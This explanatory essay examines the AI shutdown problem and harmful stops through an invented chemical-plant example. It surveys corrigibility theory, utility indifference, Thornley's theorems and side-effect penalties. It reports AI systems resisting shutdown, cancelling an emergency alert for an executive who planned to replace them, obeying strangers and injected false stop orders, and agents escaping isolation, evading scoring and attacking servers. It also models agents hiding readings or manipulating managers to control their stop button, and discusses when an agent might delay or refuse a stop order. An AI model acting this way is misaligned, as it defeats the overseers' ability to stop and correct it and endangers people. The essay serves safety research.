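Garber and colleagues study what happens when the agent and the person each see only part of the situation. If one of them knows everything the other knows, that one can safely make the decision alone, even if neither knows the whole truth. The agent can therefore always defer to a person who is better informed in this way, and it never needs to defer when it is the better informed one.

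The mixed cases are harder. In their main example, a person wants help deleting files. The person knows whether the computer has the old or the new operating system, and the agent knows whether its code suits the old or the new one. Each combination is equally likely:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the person does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, for an average of 1. Under the best joint policy, which averages 1.75, the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code does little damage on the new system, and if the agent asked about all code, the person would refuse old code on the old system, the only place it works.

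The agent skips the question here only because it can't tell the person which code it has. If it could, the person would choose correctly in all four cases and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. The plant agent should therefore send the manager its pressure readings, its estimate and the time left along with its request to open the vent.

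Giving the person more information, but not all of it, can lead the agent to act without asking. In another version of the example, letting the person see the operating system's full version number raises the average payoff from 1 to 1.33, but it also makes it best for the agent to run some code that it would previously have checked with the person. A slightly richer channel for messages can have the same effect. These results assume that both sides have exactly the same goals and that the person reasons perfectly. The finding about sending everything is also not much help if the manager has two minutes to review forty thousand sensor readings from the agent.

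Agrawal and colleagues show that agents that would each defer on their own may not defer as a group. Individual deference is enough to make the group defer when the effects of two agents' actions simply add up, but it may not be when those effects interact. At the plant, one agent might control the vent and another the cooling, and each might be less inclined to wait because of what it expects the other to do.

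### An agent that has learned everything it can

An agent in the off-switch game defers because it is uncertain, so it could stop deferring as it learns. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, develops this objection. Suppose designers leave an AI unsure which of three goals is right and have it treat people's behaviour as a clue. When people reach for the off-switch, the AI concludes that it has probably been pursuing the wrong goal and lets them switch it off.

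But the AI could instead avoid being switched off, watch people until it has worked out which goal is right, and then pursue that goal itself. It will prefer this plan if it expects to do this better than people would, and because it can foresee that, it may resist shutdown from the start. The danger is greatest if the designers made a mistake in how the AI interprets human behaviour, because it will then learn all it can, settle on a wrong goal and have no reason left to accept correction.

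A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment*, points out that the AI in the entry's example can never find the right goal because its starting beliefs rule that goal out. If its starting beliefs allow the right goal and it learns correctly, the AI is right to think that people would lose by switching it off. On this view, the real difficulties are choosing good starting beliefs and resisting commercial pressure to favor systems that act well over systems with accurate beliefs.

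The alignment researcher Paul Christiano answered that many people want an off-switch because they doubt that anyone can get those starting beliefs right. Someone still has to get them right even if the agent is uncertain about its goals. He also reported Russell's view that research on human values might keep pace with AI, so the best guess at each stage would be good enough. Christiano thought this mostly plausible for a brief period, or if AI did much of the research.

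The reply identifies where the fault would lie, but it does not answer Christiano's point. An off-switch that works only if the designers made no serious mistake fails when people need it most. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) likewise argues that a first version of any advanced system should accept redirection even if its code contains errors. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes another approach, making deference a separate goal that outranks the task.

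In ten minutes, the agent at the plant won't learn everything about human values, but it might well learn everything relevant about the reaction. The manager would then have no information to add, but the agent would still have two reasons to ask. The manager has the authority of someone who answers to the workers and their families in a way the agent can't, and may also notice a fault the agent has missed, such as a misunderstanding of its task. The game leaves out the first reason entirely.

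### An order to stop that the agent thinks is harmful

In the cases so far, the agent has asked for a decision. Sometimes people order a stop without being asked, and the agent believes that obeying would do more harm than letting the process continue.

Suppose the agent puts the chance of a release at only 0.1, so that running on means 2 expected injuries and opening the vent means 4. The manager orders the vent open. Before objecting, the agent should treat the order as evidence. If the manager is right 90 percent of the time and has sources of information that the agent lacks, the agent should raise its estimate of the chance of a release to 0.5. Running on then means 10 expected injuries, so the agent should obey even by its own reckoning. That remains true as long as the manager is right more than about 69 percent of the time. If the manager is only reading the same gauge as the agent,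 the order adds no new information, and the agent has as much reason to object as before.

An agent that still disagrees can comply, warn first, delay or refuse.

**Complying at once** is right when the stop is safe or the agent has nothing useful to add. Always requiring it is risky because the person giving the order may not know what the stop will do, as the firefighters at Lac-Mégantic didn't. An agent controlling the burning locomotive should have shut down its engine and told the firefighters that the train needed more hand brakes within the hour.

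Warning the person first would have taken a few seconds there. At the plant, a ten-second delay adds about 0.03 injuries at the rate assumed above. A warning is useful if it contains something the person can act on: what the stop will damage, how soon, and what else could be done. Once the person has heard the warning and repeated the order, giving the same warning again only delays the stop.

**Delaying** can be justified if the agent uses the time to make the stop safer, for example by lowering a robot arm's load or letting workers leave the area around a vent. Soares and colleagues' half-finished building is a harder case, because the delay could last for days. The agent should then say how long it needs and what it will do in that time, and let the people in charge end the delay early. Otherwise people can't tell whether it is shutting the process down safely or just carrying on.

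An agent can refuse a command by withholding its help or by also preventing people from acting. The plant agent might decline to open the vent itself but leave the manual valve free for the manager to turn, or it might lock the valve and so take the decision away from people. Slavkovik and colleagues propose letting a refusal stand when a command endangers others. Their proposal would be easier to accept if it covered only withholding help, though even that can be disastrous when nobody else can reach the valve in time.

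For an agent whose judgement people can't yet check, a sensible default is to warn once, make the stop as safe as time allows, and then comply. This default will sometimes cause injuries that a wiser agent would have prevented by refusing. How often depends on how the agent's judgement compares with that of the people giving orders, which is hard to measure in advance.

### A true reason and a convenient excuse

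Almost any useful system has people who depend on it, so switching it off harms someone. Any agent that has been told to stop can therefore often say truthfully that stopping would do harm, whether its real concern is the workers near the vent or the unfinished batch.

An agent's claim that stopping would do more harm than good proves little by itself. In an invented example, people give 1,000 orders to stop, and 20 of the stops would do more harm than good. The agent objects to all 20, but also to 5 percent of the other 980, because it is mistaken or wants to finish its task. Only 29 percent of its 69 objections are justified, so people who gave way every time would usually be wrong, even though the agent had identified every harmful stop.

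The people in charge may also be unable to check an agent's claim that stopping it would do harm, since the agent often has better sensors than they do. And an agent can make the claim true. If it takes over the cooling, then the alarms and then the power supply to a nearby clinic, each step makes switching it off more harmful, even if the agent doesn't intend this.

An agent's objection to being stopped is easier to trust if the agent recorded it before starting work than if the agent first raises it during an attempted shutdown. It also helps if the objection is specific enough for an engineer to check, such as that the pumps must run for another twelve minutes. Another test is whether the objection requires the agent itself to keep running. If the reaction needs someone to control it, the agent can hand control to an operator or a backup system and then switch off. An agent that accepts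 this arrangement has shown that its objection was about the process, but one that finds a new problem with every possible replacement deserves less trust.

### What developers ask of agents, and what agents have done

Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, the two best-known sets of written rules for how AI models should behave, forbid an agent to resist an order to stop but don't specify how fast it should stop when stopping is dangerous. Under the constitution, Claude may object openly to being corrected or shut down and may decline to take part, but it may not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. Under the Model Spec, models may not adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals in their own right, and they should limit side effects, particularly those that are hard to reverse.

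These rules would suit the plant fairly well. An agent that followed them would tell the manager what the vent would do and wouldn't lock the valve. Agents have a mixed record of following such rules, however.

- **Resisting shutdown.** Agrawal and colleagues cite several groups of researchers who have seen language-model agents refuse to shut down so that they could finish a task, in one case despite explicit instructions to the contrary.
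- **Letting a person die.** Lynch and colleagues (2025) reported in *Agentic Misalignment* that many models, in a deliberately artificial scenario, cancelled an emergency alert for a trapped executive who planned to replace them.
- **Obeying the wrong people.** Shapira and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents of Chaos* that agents sometimes carried out instructions from people who were not their owners.
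- **Preferring inaction.** Cheung and colleagues (2025) found that language models giving moral advice favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did.

The last two findings suggest risks beyond the usual worry that agents will ignore orders. An agent that obeys strangers might open the vent because a passer-by told it to. An agent that leans towards doing nothing would tend to leave the vent shut, which is the worse mistake at the plant. Neither study tested a process that the agent had started itself, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to such cases.

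Events outside contrived scenarios also give reason for caution. Perez describes a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026 with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that the company meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. They tried to evade the system that scored them, and 700 of them joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, the people responsible for the agents couldn't decide anything about this process because they didn't know their agents had started it.

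On this evidence, it would be unwise to give current agents broad discretion to overrule a stop order. The evidence is less clear on whether to give them the narrower discretion to carry out a specific stop, such as opening the vent, when a reading passes an agreed limit and nobody has answered. That resembles the automatic shutdown systems that process plants already use, and engineers can test it before they rely on it.

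### Who has the legal power to stop a system

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires a stop button, but Perez notes that such requirements rarely settle who may stop the system, when they may do it, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The plant's shift operator couldn't use the Act to decide whether to press the button when the vent will injure colleagues.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" and to take into account that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill that September.

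The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order a stop. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose computing power cost more than $100 million. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary could order such steps after determining that a serious incident had occurred, such as an AI system's unintended conduct killing at least 10 people or causing $100 million of damage.

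An order would take effect immediately. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. Disobeying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill does address harmful stops, but oddly it does so in its instructions for writing the rules on what companies must be able to do. Those instructions require the Secretary to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and gentler measures such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup. The paragraph on emergency orders doesn't repeat this requirement. It requires the company's action to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy of such incident", which covers the harm from letting the system run but not the harm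 from stopping it.

Two of the definitions would also cause problems at the plant. The bill counts interference with a lawful instruction to shut down a covered system as an incident in its own right, with no exception for an agent that delays to keep a reactor cool. Without misconduct of this kind by the AI, the Secretary can act only after serious harm has been done, so a release that was about to injure 20 people, none of them fatally, might not qualify. A regulator could perhaps fix the first problem by treating an orderly shutdown as compliance, but fixing the second would require changing the bill's text.

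U.S. House records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. Hall reported in mid-September that it was still in committee. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

Legal authority to stop a system is of little use without access to its controls. Feldgoise and colleagues note that the party with technical control may be neither the developer nor the owner, so an official ordering a stop first has to find out who that party is and how to contact them. In the incidents that Perez studied, what was missing was mostly the legal or institutional power to intervene for informational, economic and social harms, and the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. A plant like the invented one is a physical process under an agent's control, so on Perez's figures its owners should worry first about whether the stop works.

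Even people with the authority and means to stop a process may not want to. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that shutting a system down has competitive and operational costs, so companies' incentives don't favour it. The plant manager has a similar conflict of interest if stopping would lose the company a $3 million batch. That is a reason to decide in advance who makes the call, and to consider choosing someone whose bonus doesn't depend on production.

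A government that orders a stop can also cause wider effects than it intended. On 12 June 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Perez reports that the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including organisations that were using one of them to defend computer networks. The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards but published no specific finding about national security. Anthropic disputed the order but complied, and restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a new filter to block the method.

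## Giving an agent goals that let it be stopped safely

People can't rely on an order to stop if the agent can disable the control or talk them out of using it. Soares and colleagues ask what goals would leave an agent with no reason to do either, and call this the shutdown problem. A programmer can make a simple program halt at the press of a button, so the problem arises only with agents capable enough to break the button, mislead the people near it or build other agents that have no button.

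Their model has three steps. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts once more. The programmers have written two goals for it. The normal goal scores how well it does its task, and may contain mistakes. The shutdown goal scores how well it shuts down. They want to combine the two so that the agent:

1. shuts down if somebody presses the button;
2. doesn't try to prevent the press;
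3. doesn't press the button itself or get anyone else to press it;
4. builds new agents, or new versions of itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too;
5. otherwise pursues the normal goal.

Writing a shutdown routine into an agent's code is not enough. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry in an online reference on AI alignment, points out that an agent able to rewrite its own code would remove a routine that got in the way of its goal. Penalties for tampering are also weak, because the agent still has a reason to look for ways to tamper that the penalty doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues compare this to fixing a bread-burning toaster by adding a cooling element to counteract the heater.

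### Too little reward for stopping, or too much

The simplest combination scores the agent on its normal goal unless somebody presses the button, in which case the agent gets a fixed reward for shutting down. Suppose the agent at the invented plant expects 100 points for finishing its batch and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the manager will press the button. It can cut that chance to 10 percent by hiding a pressure reading or raise it to 90 percent by alarming the manager. Either trick takes time and lowers the batch's score by 5 points, but the loss counts only if the batch continues.

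| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Hide the reading | Alarm the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75.0 | 90.5 | 54.5 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 150 | 125.0 | 100.5 | 144.5 |

With a reward of 50, the agent does best by hiding the reading, and with 150 it does best by alarming the manager. It avoids both only if the reward is between about 89 and 101 points. That range shrinks as the agent loses less by manipulating, and if it loses nothing, only a reward of exactly 100 works. Soares and colleagues prove more generally that whenever such tricks are available, a low enough reward makes the agent prevent the press and a high enough one makes it provoke the press.

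Provoking a shutdown may be the more dangerous of the two. An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm so that people press it. At the plant, it could overheat the vessel on purpose. If the manager then had to open the vent, the agent would have caused both the danger and the injuries from the venting.

A fixed reward for being stopped also soon becomes the wrong size. If the price of the product doubles halfway through the batch, finishing is worth more than the reward, and an agent that was indifferent to the stop button now has a reason to keep people from pressing it.

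### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed a reward that adjusts itself, a method known as utility indifference. Let N be the agent's score on the normal goal, D its score on the shutdown goal and *a* its first action. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent's overall score U is:

- U = N if nobody presses the button;
- U = D + f(a) if somebody does, where f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[D | press; a].

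The correction term f is the score the agent would have expected if nobody pressed the button, minus the score it expects from shutting down. If it expects 100 from the batch and 20 from an orderly shutdown, f is 80, and it expects a total of 100 whether or not somebody presses the button. It therefore won't give up any of its score to make a press more or less likely. Once somebody has pressed the button, the agent acts on the shutdown goal alone, because nothing it does after that can change f.

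A coin toss shows a flaw in the correction term. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it can also build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score given no press is 10. The correction term gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore builds the arm, which it rates at 10 against 5 for watching, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads.

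An agent like this acts as if it could prevent bad news by arranging to be switched off when the news arrives. At the plant, it might rig its button to be pressed automatically whenever a batch fails. If the button also opened the vent, every failed batch would injure 4 workers. Soares and colleagues add that an agent with no access to its button might commit itself to destructive acts whenever it gets bad news, so that people would press the button for it.

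Attempts to fix this have run into similar problems. Arbital describes one that gives the two goals fixed weights of 75 and 25 percent, whatever the real chance that the button will be pressed. Suppose an asteroid is 99 percent likely to hit the Earth. The agent commits to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits, and then behaves as though this cut the chance of an impact to 25 percent.

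### An agent that pays nothing to keep its machinery stoppable

Another failure of utility indifference bears directly on harmful stops. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and writing the software for its heavy machinery. With a little extra work, it could make the machines come to a safe halt when somebody presses the button. Suppose that work costs 1 point, and that machines which ignore the button would be a disaster after a press:

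| | Quick software | Stoppable software |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, if nobody presses | 100 | 99 |
| Shutdown goal, if somebody presses | −1,000 | 20 |
| Correction term | 1,100 | 79 |
| Total, if somebody presses | 100 | 99 |

The agent compares 100 with 99 and writes the quick software. The correction term exactly cancels the loss from the disaster, however large. Soares and colleagues prove that this agent would accept any loss in its ability to be stopped in exchange for any gain on the normal goal, however small.

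This is one way a stop can cause harm. Somebody presses the button, the agent obeys and shuts down, but the machines keep running. Because the agent saved a little effort weeks earlier, the people on the site may have only crude and dangerous ways to halt the machines, such as cutting the power to a crane with a load in the air.

The problem is hard to remove because it comes from the same feature that keeps the agent from interfering with the button. The formula makes the agent plan as though nobody will ever press the button, so the agent has no reason to prepare for a press. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on staying stoppable. They reject "at all costs" as an answer, since the agent could then waste valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

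### The building site

Utility indifference assumes that the agent's shutdown goal has already been specified, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. An agent that runs on one computer and has barely affected the outside world could shut down by saving itself to disk and turning off the power. Shutting down is harder in their example of a half-finished building, where the agent must either give up control of its heavy machinery or stay active to take the building down.

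Dropping control is dangerous if a crane is holding a steel beam over a road or a pump is keeping a trench dry. In the simplest version of the model, every action that counts as shutting down earns the same reward, so the agent has no reason to lower the beam before letting go.

An agent that stays active keeps working after people have decided to stop it, and they may have decided this because they no longer trust it. Its shutdown goal was also written by the same programmers who may have made a mistake in its normal goal. Soares and colleagues warn that any policy requiring an agent to dispose of dangerous materials is open to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, an outcome that satisfies a goal's wording but defeats its purpose. An agent told to leave the site safe might demolish a sound building because an empty lot has fewer hazards, or keep inspecting the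 site for a year.

The right answer probably depends on why people want to stop. If the money has run out, a few more hours of careful work by the agent do little harm. If the agent has been deceiving its operators, every extra hour is a risk, and someone else should lower the beam if possible. A single stop button doesn't distinguish between these situations, so a site like this might need two controls, one that gives the agent time to make things safe and one that hands the machinery straight to people or a backup system.

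Arbital outlines a shutdown goal between the two extremes, in which the agent halts its tasks "in a way that minimizes their further impact" and then becomes inactive. This goal would favour lowering the beam over dropping it or demolishing the building, but it depends on a good measure of impact, which is the subject of research on side-effect penalties.

### Learning as if nobody will interrupt

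In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong study agents that learn from rewards by trial and error. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, a person has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. The robot may therefore learn to stay indoors, although its owners would rather it fetched boxes.

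"Safely Interruptible Agents" proposes that an interruption temporarily replace the agent's own choice of actions with an interruption policy that its designers have written. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if repeated interruptions leave no lasting bias in its behavior, so that it ends up acting as though nobody will ever interrupt it again.

Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning, a common method, values a situation by the best action available next, even if an interruption forced a different one. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible under standard conditions. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the agent actually took next, so interruptions lower its estimate of the situations that lead to them, but a simple change to Sarsa fixes this.

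*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, includes a puzzle based on the same idea. One square on the grid has a 50 percent chance of interrupting an agent that enters it, and a button elsewhere disables the interruption. An agent that seeks the highest reward uses the button, while a safely interruptible agent does not.

This approach has an advantage when stopping does harm, because the interruption policy need not be a dead halt. Orseau and Armstrong mention a robot that steps back from a cliff, and the designers of a building site could write a policy that lowers loads first. But the agent doesn't learn to make interruptions less harmful, so designers have to foresee the dangers themselves. Suppose a robot can carry acid either down a crowded corridor, where a sudden halt would spill it on people, or by a slightly longer empty route. A Q-learner would count the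 spill against the forced halt and not against the corridor, so it would keep using the corridor.

### Thornley's theorems

The results so far concern agents that maximise a score. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about a wider class of agents. Each theorem assumes conditions that look modest, such as transitive preferences (an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C).

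The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. It assumes that the agent has no preference for or against tampering itself. If the agent prefers the outcome in which the button stays unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent a press, and if it prefers the one in which it is pressed, it will try to cause a press.

According to the Second Theorem, useful agents will often have a reason to want the shutdown button pressed or unpressed. Suppose an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts before it shuts down, after either a short run or a long one, and always prefers more facts in runs of the same length. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, the agent can be indifferent in at most 6. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed. This result requires completeness, meaning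 that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.

The Third Theorem says that a patient agent, one willing to give up a little now for more later, will in some cases also give up something now to control the shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up for that control, but patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* objects that the First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. A dog may want to eat something it found in the street and still drop it when its owner says so. A request to stop is also evidence that something is wrong, as in the off-switch game. Thornley doubts that developers could ever be confident that they had trained a general and strong enough aversion to tampering. The objection does show that an agent that cares about people's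 requests need not resist them, but it doesn't give anyone a way to check whether a particular agent cares.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* also changes the problem in two ways that suit the plant. First, it requires agents to shut down on request in specified circumstances, because the best behaviour may differ between situations. Second, it drops the rule against causing a shutdown request, because an agent might be right to encourage such a request if its actions would lead to catastrophe. If the plant's reaction is running out of control, the agent should tell the manager, even though this makes the manager more likely to press the button. An agent trained too strictly never to cause a button press might not report the problem.

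Thornley suggested exploring agents with incomplete preferences. In the resulting proposal, an agent has preferences only between histories of the same length, where a history runs until the agent shuts down. It prefers more facts to fewer in a ten-minute history but has no preference between ten minutes and twenty, so it won't give anything up to run longer. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Carissa Cullen and colleagues reported in 2026 that they had trained agents this way in small grid puzzles. The agents chose almost evenly among the available lengths and did nearly as well as possible within each. The drawback is that such an agent keeps choosing lengths at random, however much more good it could do in a longer history.

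An agent that has no preference between histories of different lengths could hurt people when stopping is harmful. Suppose the plant agent can either shut down at once, which injures 4 workers, or keep the cooling on for ten more minutes and then shut down with nobody hurt. The second history is longer, so the agent has no preference between the two, and if its training worked perfectly it would injure the workers about half the time. Designers could avoid this by having a separate system run the cooling for those ten minutes, so that both histories are equally long.

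### Putting the stop command above everything else

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give obedience to the stop command absolute priority. They first consider adding a bonus for obeying. A bonus of 100 outweighs one task worth 40 but not three, which are worth 120 together, so the bonus would have to grow with the agent's workload. An infinite bonus would always be large enough, but it would make every obedient option worth infinity, so the agent couldn't tell good work from bad.

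The proposed solution gives the agent separate scores for obedience and for its task. The agent compares its options by obedience first and uses the task score only to break ties, so doing better at the task can never make up for disobeying.

The same is true of harm if injuries count only in the task score. An agent ordered to open the vent would open it however many workers were standing beneath it. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the value of an emergency stop doesn't depend on what the agent is doing, but that assumption fails when stopping does harm. They rely on something outside the agent to handle the consequences. When an autopilot shuts down, a qualified pilot takes over, and a system with no human operator goes into a fail-safe state. This works well for aircraft, which already carry pilots, but a plant that can reach a safe state only by venting would have to be rebuilt before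 it could fail safely.

They would place both "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the very top of the ranking. These rules conflict when a stop could kill someone, so designers would have to decide which comes first. If "comply with shutdown" comes first, the agent would stop no matter how many people died as a result. Putting "do not kill" first also causes problems. Benavoli and colleagues note that a robot taking this rule literally might refuse to drive out for coffee, because any drive could end in a fatal accident. By the same reasoning, it could refuse almost any order to stop heavy machinery.

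The ranking still allows a gentle stop. If lowering a beam and dropping it both count as obeying, the agent chooses between them using the lower-ranked score, and designers can include injuries in that score. The definition of "stop" must then allow enough time to lower the beam.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks deference, access to the off-switch, and truthful communication above the task. It also proves that neither corrigibility nor net benefit to humans guarantees the other. For example, if the manager orders the vent opened when no release was coming, a perfectly corrigible agent obeys and 4 people are hurt needlessly.

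### Agents that seek shutdown

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson propose agents whose only final goal is their own shutdown. People would keep the off-switch out of the agent's reach and offer access in return for useful work. If developers are worried about hacking, they can lock the switch in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open. An agent that learns to hack would then open the safe and switch itself off before it does any damage.

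Soares and colleagues argued that an agent like this would manipulate people into shutting it down. Goldstein and Robinson reply that if the manipulation succeeds, the agent merely shuts down, and the developers can start again with another one. That is plausible in a laboratory, but at the plant the agent would leave a reaction running out of control. The reply also doesn't cover manipulation that is harmful in itself, such as starting a fire so that people will shut the agent down.

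*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, a paper by Conitzer presented in 2026, develops a version in which the agent's main goal is shutdown and useful work comes second. The agent runs inside two nested sandboxes (restricted computing environments). The inner one is deliberately weak, and breaking out of it gives the agent access to a simple off-switch. One such switch could be a public web page that triggers the shutdown when the agent visits it, so an agent that gained unrestricted internet access would turn itself off immediately.

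Conitzer notes that an agent whose goal is to shut down might do so in a terrible way, such as by blowing up the world, or might first make large changes to be sure of succeeding. The goal should therefore be to shut down quickly and gracefully. These two aims conflict on a building site, where lowering a beam takes longer than dropping it. Designers would have to specify how much delay to accept for a graceful shutdown.

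People might also come to rely on an agent that fails for years to reach its off-switch, then one day succeeds and shuts down when nobody has ordered the stop or prepared for it. Conitzer suggests giving the agent escape puzzles that it will solve either immediately or never, and admits that going back to an earlier model might not help if the damage was immediate.

### A stop button that leaves the plan running

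The forum post *Stop button* proposes an agent that judges each plan in two imagined worlds, one in which people want to press the button and one in which they don't. The agent treats their wishes as fixed in each world, whatever it does. A plan is good in the first world if pressing the button works and the agent stops, and good in the second if it achieves the agent's normal goal.

The agent would do badly in the first world if it disabled the button, and in the second if it pressed the button unprompted. It would also gain nothing by frightening or charming people, because it evaluates plans as though nothing could change their wishes. This is meant to remove the motive for manipulation without the need to balance rewards.

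The post concedes that the method is "not stable under delegation". If the agent has already set a plan in motion, it will let people press the button and may even help them, but it has no incentive to make the button stop the plan too. In one of the post's scenarios, the agent stops on command while its drones carry on and kill everyone, and this outcome scores high in both worlds. A commenter points out that the agent has a positive reason to build a copy of itself with no button.

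As with the drones, the agent at the plant gets a full score for switching itself off, even if it leaves a runaway reaction in the vessel. Its score for stopping never includes the damage, whereas under utility indifference the shutdown goal can include it, although the correction term then cancels it. The post suggests also measuring the agent's impact in a world where somebody has pressed the button, but its author had not worked the idea out. Something like this seems necessary for any agent that starts processes that can continue after it shuts down.

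### What current agents do when told to stop

Current agents are mostly language models trained to follow instructions, and nobody has written out their goals as a formula, so tests are a better guide to their behaviour than the theorems. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted orders to stop into records of agents working on software tasks. They ran 63,000 tests on seven models and let each model check a digital signature to confirm that an order was genuine.

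The models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on one set of tasks, 1.4 percent on another and 3.6 percent on the third. The highest failure rate was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B, a small open-weight model. Some agents carried on even after confirming the signature. In one case, the model Kimi K3 asked to postpone a scheduled shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted".

On the third set of tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 always complied with the order when it could check a signature, but failed to comply 23 percent of the time when the order arrived as plain text. Qwen's failure rate rose to 47.5 percent.

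Biyani and colleagues also hid false, unsigned stop orders in files that the agents read while working. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32, and Fable 5 obeyed one. In most software work a false stop order is a nuisance, but where stopping injures people, anyone able to insert one could use the agent to hurt them. A plant where stopping is harmful therefore needs a way to authenticate stop orders, however obedient its agent is.

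An earlier experiment suggests that clear instructions matter too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models got round the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, researchers told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared.

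None of this shows how agents behave when stopping is harmful. Biyani and colleagues count any request to postpone a shutdown as a failure to comply. That is sensible when the agent is only trying to finish fixing a program, but an agent that asked for ten minutes to cool a reactor would also fail. Training models to score perfectly on such a test could produce agents that stop immediately even when doing so is dangerous. A test for harmful stops would need tasks that are dangerous to leave half done, such as moving a hospital's records between databases, and would have to check whether the agent used a delay only to reach a safe stopping point.

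## Making an agent count harm it has already set going

An agent can obey every order to stop and still leave a reaction running, because its score doesn't count the damage. Its designers could list everything it must not harm, but they would forget something. A more general approach is to use side-effect penalties, which reduce the agent's reward when it changes the world more than its task requires.

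Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this total at each step:

total reward = r − β · d(s, s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the actual state of the world, and s′ is the baseline state it is compared with. The function d measures the distance between the two states, and β sets how much that distance matters. If a robot would gain 1 point by walking through a vase but lose 5 for breaking it, it walks around the vase. If it would earn 50 points for making an omelette and lose 5 for breaking the eggs, it breaks the eggs. The designer doesn't have to write a rule about vases or eggs to get these results.

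A poor choice of d can still cause harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an AI system that runs a chemical plant and loses reward for the mass of waste it releases. The system will choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen.

### Three baselines

At the invented plant, the decision to vent depends mainly on the baseline. Researchers have concentrated on three:

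- the **starting state**, meaning the world as it was when the agent began;
- the **never-acted** baseline, meaning the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing since it began;
- the **from-now-on** baseline, meaning the world as it will be if the agent does nothing from this moment.

In the literature, the never-acted baseline is usually called "inaction" and the from-now-on baseline "stepwise inaction".

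Suppose the agent has started the reaction and now knows the release is certain. The vent always works, and the 4 workers it would injure are not among the 20 people in the path of the gas. For illustration, let the penalty be one point for each person whose health ends up different from the baseline.

| Baseline | Run on | Open the vent, if every change counts | Open the vent, if only losses count |
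|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| Never acted | 20 | 4 | 4 |
| From now on | 0 | 24 | 4 |

Nobody is hurt in the starting state or in the never-acted world, so with either as the baseline, the agent gets its lowest penalty by venting. Under the from-now-on baseline, the release is already the default, so letting it happen adds no penalty. Venting changes the outcome for 24 people, 20 for the better and 4 for the worse. Even if the penalty ignores the improvements, venting adds 4 points, so the agent lets the release happen.

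### Paying for the harm at the start

In its simplest form, the from-now-on baseline misses any delayed effect. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the baseline already includes the broken vase by the time it hits the ground. Researchers therefore add a form of look-ahead called inaction rollouts. The agent predicts what will happen if it takes an action and then does nothing more, and compares that with what will happen if it does nothing at all.

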